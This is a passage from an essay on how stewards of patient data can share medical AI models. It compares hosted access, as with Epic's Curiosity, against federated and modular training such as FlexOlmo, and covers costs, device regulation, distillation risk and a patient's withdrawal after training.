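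Epic's Cosmos database, which covers 304 million patients according to Epic's *About Cosmos*, follows a similar rule. Only approved people connected with a participating organisation can get direct access. UC Davis Health tells its researchers that they can export only aggregate files or images, not individual patients' rows, and only after Epic's staff have reviewed the files by hand, so it seems they couldn't export a model's weights.

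### Running the model as a service

Under hosted access, a hospital sends a patient's recent history to the host, which is the steward or its agent. The host checks that the hospital has approval for bed planning, runs the model, returns a risk of 30% and logs the request. If the steward later finds in the log that the hospital has been scoring people who were never its patients, it can ask why and suspend the account.

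The largest health example is Epic's Curiosity, a family of models trained on Cosmos. Researchers at participating organisations have had access to it since February 2026, as Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues (2026) report in *Curiosity-0826-4B*. They use it in what Epic calls a virtual lab. The newest version has 4.3 billion weights and, like Foresight, simulates how a patient's history might continue.

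Epic (2026) also says researchers can query Curiosity but cannot extract patient data. Hosting does not stop black-box attacks, so a steward that copies this arrangement should test the model against them before opening the service.

Curiosity provides weaker evidence that hosting works in everyday care. Epic plans to evaluate each use separately before hospitals rely on it. Nagarathnam and colleagues want checks on whether the predicted risks are accurate at individual hospitals, and studies of whether the predictions help.

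### What hosting costs

A model that outputs one probability may need little computing, but a generative model needs more because the host may have to simulate a patient's future 100 times to produce one forecast.

Staff are likely to cost more than computers if doctors need the service at night. Suppose a host employs five engineers at £60,000 a year each, or £300,000 in total (invented figures). If 100 hospitals share the cost, each pays £3,000 a year. A rare disease registry with the same staff that serves three specialist clinics would have to charge each of them £100,000.

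Hosting a model for patient care also brings legal duties. In the UK and the EU, software intended to help diagnose or predict illness in individual patients normally counts as a medical device. Its manufacturer needs clinical evidence and must watch for problems after hospitals start using it. EU law partially exempts hospitals that make devices for their own patients, but a steward that supplies predictions to other organisations probably can't rely on this exemption. If the model wrongly labels a patient as low-risk and she dies, her family might sue the host as well as the hospital. A charity may prefer to pay a company to take on these duties, but the company would then hold the weights, so the charity would need a strict contract with it.

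The power to withdraw service is also hard to use. UK Biobank's closure delayed theses and research projects, and switching off a model that an emergency department relies on could harm patients. The steward should be able to suspend one hospital's access without cutting off the rest, and hospitals should have a plan for working without the model.

### What users can still do with the answers

A user can distil a hosted model by training a copy on its predictions. If 100,000 predictions are enough, a hospital that scores 300 patients a day will have them after about 11 months of ordinary use. A limit on the number of queries therefore can't reliably separate copying from ordinary clinical use.

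The host can make copying harder by revealing less. It could return "low", "medium" or "high" instead of an exact percentage, and withhold the simulated histories. This makes a copy cruder, but also the answers less useful to doctors. The host can also forbid training on the outputs by contract, and it at least knows who signed.

Misuse of permitted answers is harder to detect. A hospital could score its own patients for bed planning and then pass the scores to an insurer, and every query in the log would look normal.

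Logging also creates a new privacy problem, because the queries contain the histories of patients who may have no connection with the steward. *PrivTru* (Gehring and Tschorsch, 2025) addresses a similar problem for ordinary database queries. Its system works out the least information it needs from each source. To find out who is over 30, for example, it can ask for a yes or no instead of each person's age. A model's host could likewise request only the fields the model uses, and delete them soon afterwards while keeping a record of who asked and for what purpose. However, keeping less data would limit what the host could investigate later.

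### Federated training

In federated training, each hospital trains a copy of the same model on its own patients' records and sends the new weights to a central server. The server averages them and sends the result back for another round. The records stay in the hospitals, but the weights can contain some information about individual patients.

Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, tested this on 122,251 intensive care stays from three American health systems. They trained a model with 76.9 million weights to predict the next event in a patient's stay, then used what it had learned from the first 24 hours to predict 12 later outcomes, such as death or the need for a ventilator.

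The table shows the average ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a model predicts a higher risk for a random patient who had the outcome than for one who didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

| Training records | University of Chicago | Northwestern | Beth Israel Deaconess |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital's own | 0.770 | 0.794 | 0.798 |
| All three, federated | 0.770 | 0.790 | 0.784 |
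| All three, pooled | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.808 |

Federated training scored within about 0.01 to 0.02 of training on pooled records, and five to ten rounds gave nearly all the benefit. But when the server used a more elaborate method to combine the weights, the score was 0.13 to 0.17 below pooling.

But the federated model was no better than the models the hospitals had trained alone. The other hospitals' data therefore had almost no bargaining value to a hospital with plenty of its own. Small hospitals have more to gain, because local models generally needed data from several thousand patients to match the federated one.

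This experiment barely tested the practical difficulties. Burkhart and colleagues had brought the records together to make the comparison, and experts had already converted them to a common format. The hospitals in a real network all have to agree on that format, make their computer systems work together, and get their lawyers to cooperate.

The Cancer AI Alliance is trying to do this. Dana-Farber, a cancer centre in Boston, runs the alliance's federated platform with Fred Hutch, Memorial Sloan Kettering and Johns Hopkins, with support from companies including Google and Microsoft. Models train on data stored within each centre (American Hospital Association, *Fred Hutch helps lead AI collaboration to transform cancer research and care*). The platform started in October 2025 with eight projects and data from more than a million patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer AI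 Alliance debuts cancer research platform*. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Johns Hopkins Researchers Launch Projects Under the Cancer AI Alliance* (2025) reported hopes of expanding to dozens of models within a year. Fred Hutch (2026) said in March that its researchers were still testing whether the platform could speed up their work.

Federated training leaves open who controls the trained model. Every hospital normally receives the averaged weights, so any of them could publish the model or sell it to an insurer. The hospitals would need to agree on a host before training and delete their own copies afterwards.

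### Modular training and FlexOlmo

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, developed a different way to divide up training. In FlexOlmo, whose maths and code scores appeared earlier, each data owner contributes a separate part of the model. Shi and colleagues built it in four steps:

1. They trained the public model on a trillion tokens of web text.
2. For each data owner, they froze a copy of this model and trained a new module beside it on the owner's data.
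3. They added the modules to the public model, along with a list of numbers summarising each owner's texts.
4. A router, the part that directs text through the model, compared each piece of text with those summaries and sent it to the most suitable modules.

The modules work together because each was trained alongside the same frozen model. With seven of them, the average score on 31 tasks rose from 42.4 to 52.4. But in a smaller test with three modules, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8, below the 51.5 of a model trained on all the data at once with about twice the computing.

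To withdraw an owner's data, the host deletes that owner's module and its entry in the router. In the test described earlier, removing the news module lowered scores on other subjects only slightly. The possible loss on news was also small, since the seven modules together had raised that score only from 76.0 to 80.7. If all seven owners left, users would have only the public model, with its average score of 42.4.

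Developers have to design a model from the start so that parts of it can be removed. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) tested an ordinary model made of many small modules. When they kept only the most relevant quarter of the modules for each subject, its score fell by about 10 percentage points. Their own model, also called EMO, which they had trained to work with fewer modules, lost about one point. But EMO's modules formed during training on everyone's data together, so none of them corresponds to a particular hospital.

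FlexOlmo's router summaries could leak private information, because each begins as an average of the owner's private texts. *MetaMoE* (2026) points out that one document affects this average more when the owner has few documents. It proposes mixing in public texts, which would be worth doing for a small collection such as a rare disease registry.

Ai2 (2025) claimed that FlexOlmo keeps data owners in control even after deployment. This is true only while the owner or a trusted host controls the weights, and Ai2 has published FlexOlmo's weights. If somebody trains the combined model further or distils it, what one module learned can also spread to other weights, so removing that module no longer guarantees that everything it learned is gone.

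Making modules easier to use can make them harder to remove. *FlexMoRE* (2026), from a Danish project, replaces most of FlexOlmo's full-size modules with much smaller ones. According to Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026), the best version beat full-size modules with less than a third of the weights. The project aims to let users download the modules they need and run them on their own computers. This would help a hospital with little computing power, but a module's owner could not recall the downloaded copies.

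Modular training is also unproven with patient records. Shi and colleagues used data such as news and Reddit posts in place of private data. Ai2 says hospitals could benefit from the Danish project but doesn't report that any has contributed a module.

### What a participant's withdrawal can mean after training

When a hospital leaves a project, the project can remove that hospital's module. If a single patient withdraws, the hospital would have to retrain the module without her record, because the module also learned from thousands of other patients. In FlexOlmo, each module was trained on 50 billion tokens, a twentieth as many as the public model. With a federated model, all the hospitals would have to repeat the training, because averaging has mixed her record's influence into the shared weights.

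A steward that hosts an ordinary model can retrain it periodically, as NHS England could with Foresight, and replace the old version for every user at once. For a larger model, unlearning would be quicker than retraining, but the experiments showed that it often leaves the knowledge in the model.

A steward that controls every copy of the weights could therefore make this promise to participants:

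> If you withdraw, we will leave your record out of all new training. Within 12 months we will replace any model that learned from your record and delete the old version. We cannot change published findings or decisions that people have already made using the model.

If the weights are public, the steward can be certain of keeping only the first sentence of that promise. Participants need to know this before training starts, since withdrawing later won't help them much.

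The steward should normally process withdrawals in batches. If it retrained the model after one patient withdrew, someone who had saved the model's earlier answers could compare them with the new ones and perhaps learn something about her. A batch of several hundred withdrawals makes this much harder, though each patient waits longer.

### Choosing between the options

| Option | Control the steward keeps | Main cost | Scientific and clinical use | Use by health stewards |
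|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings only | Strong over the model, none over published findings | Checking outputs | Good for research, little use for individual predictions | UK LLC bans models from leaving; Cosmos allows out only aggregate files and images |
| Hosted access | Strong over who may query the model, weak over what they do with the answers | Running a reliable service and meeting device rules | Outside testing and, potentially, patient care | Epic hosts Curiosity for researchers; Dementias Platform UK offers hosting as an alternative to release |
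| Federated training | Strong over records, weak over the model unless the hospitals agree on a host | Common formats and coordination | Most useful to hospitals with few patients | Four centres in the Cancer AI Alliance, with over a million patients |
| Modular training | An owner can remove its part while a trusted host has the weights | Training a module and running a larger model | Promising in tests on general text | No known example with patient records |

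For the speech model, I would choose hosted access, because clinicians need a prediction for each patient and the hospital can't let a recruiter have the weights. For the admissions model, the hospital should first find out whether a simple score does nearly as well. Federated or modular training makes sense when hospitals can't pool their records, but a host should still hold the finished model.

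A small registry could share that host with other stewards to split the £300,000 staff bill. The host would need very good security, because a single break-in could release all their models.
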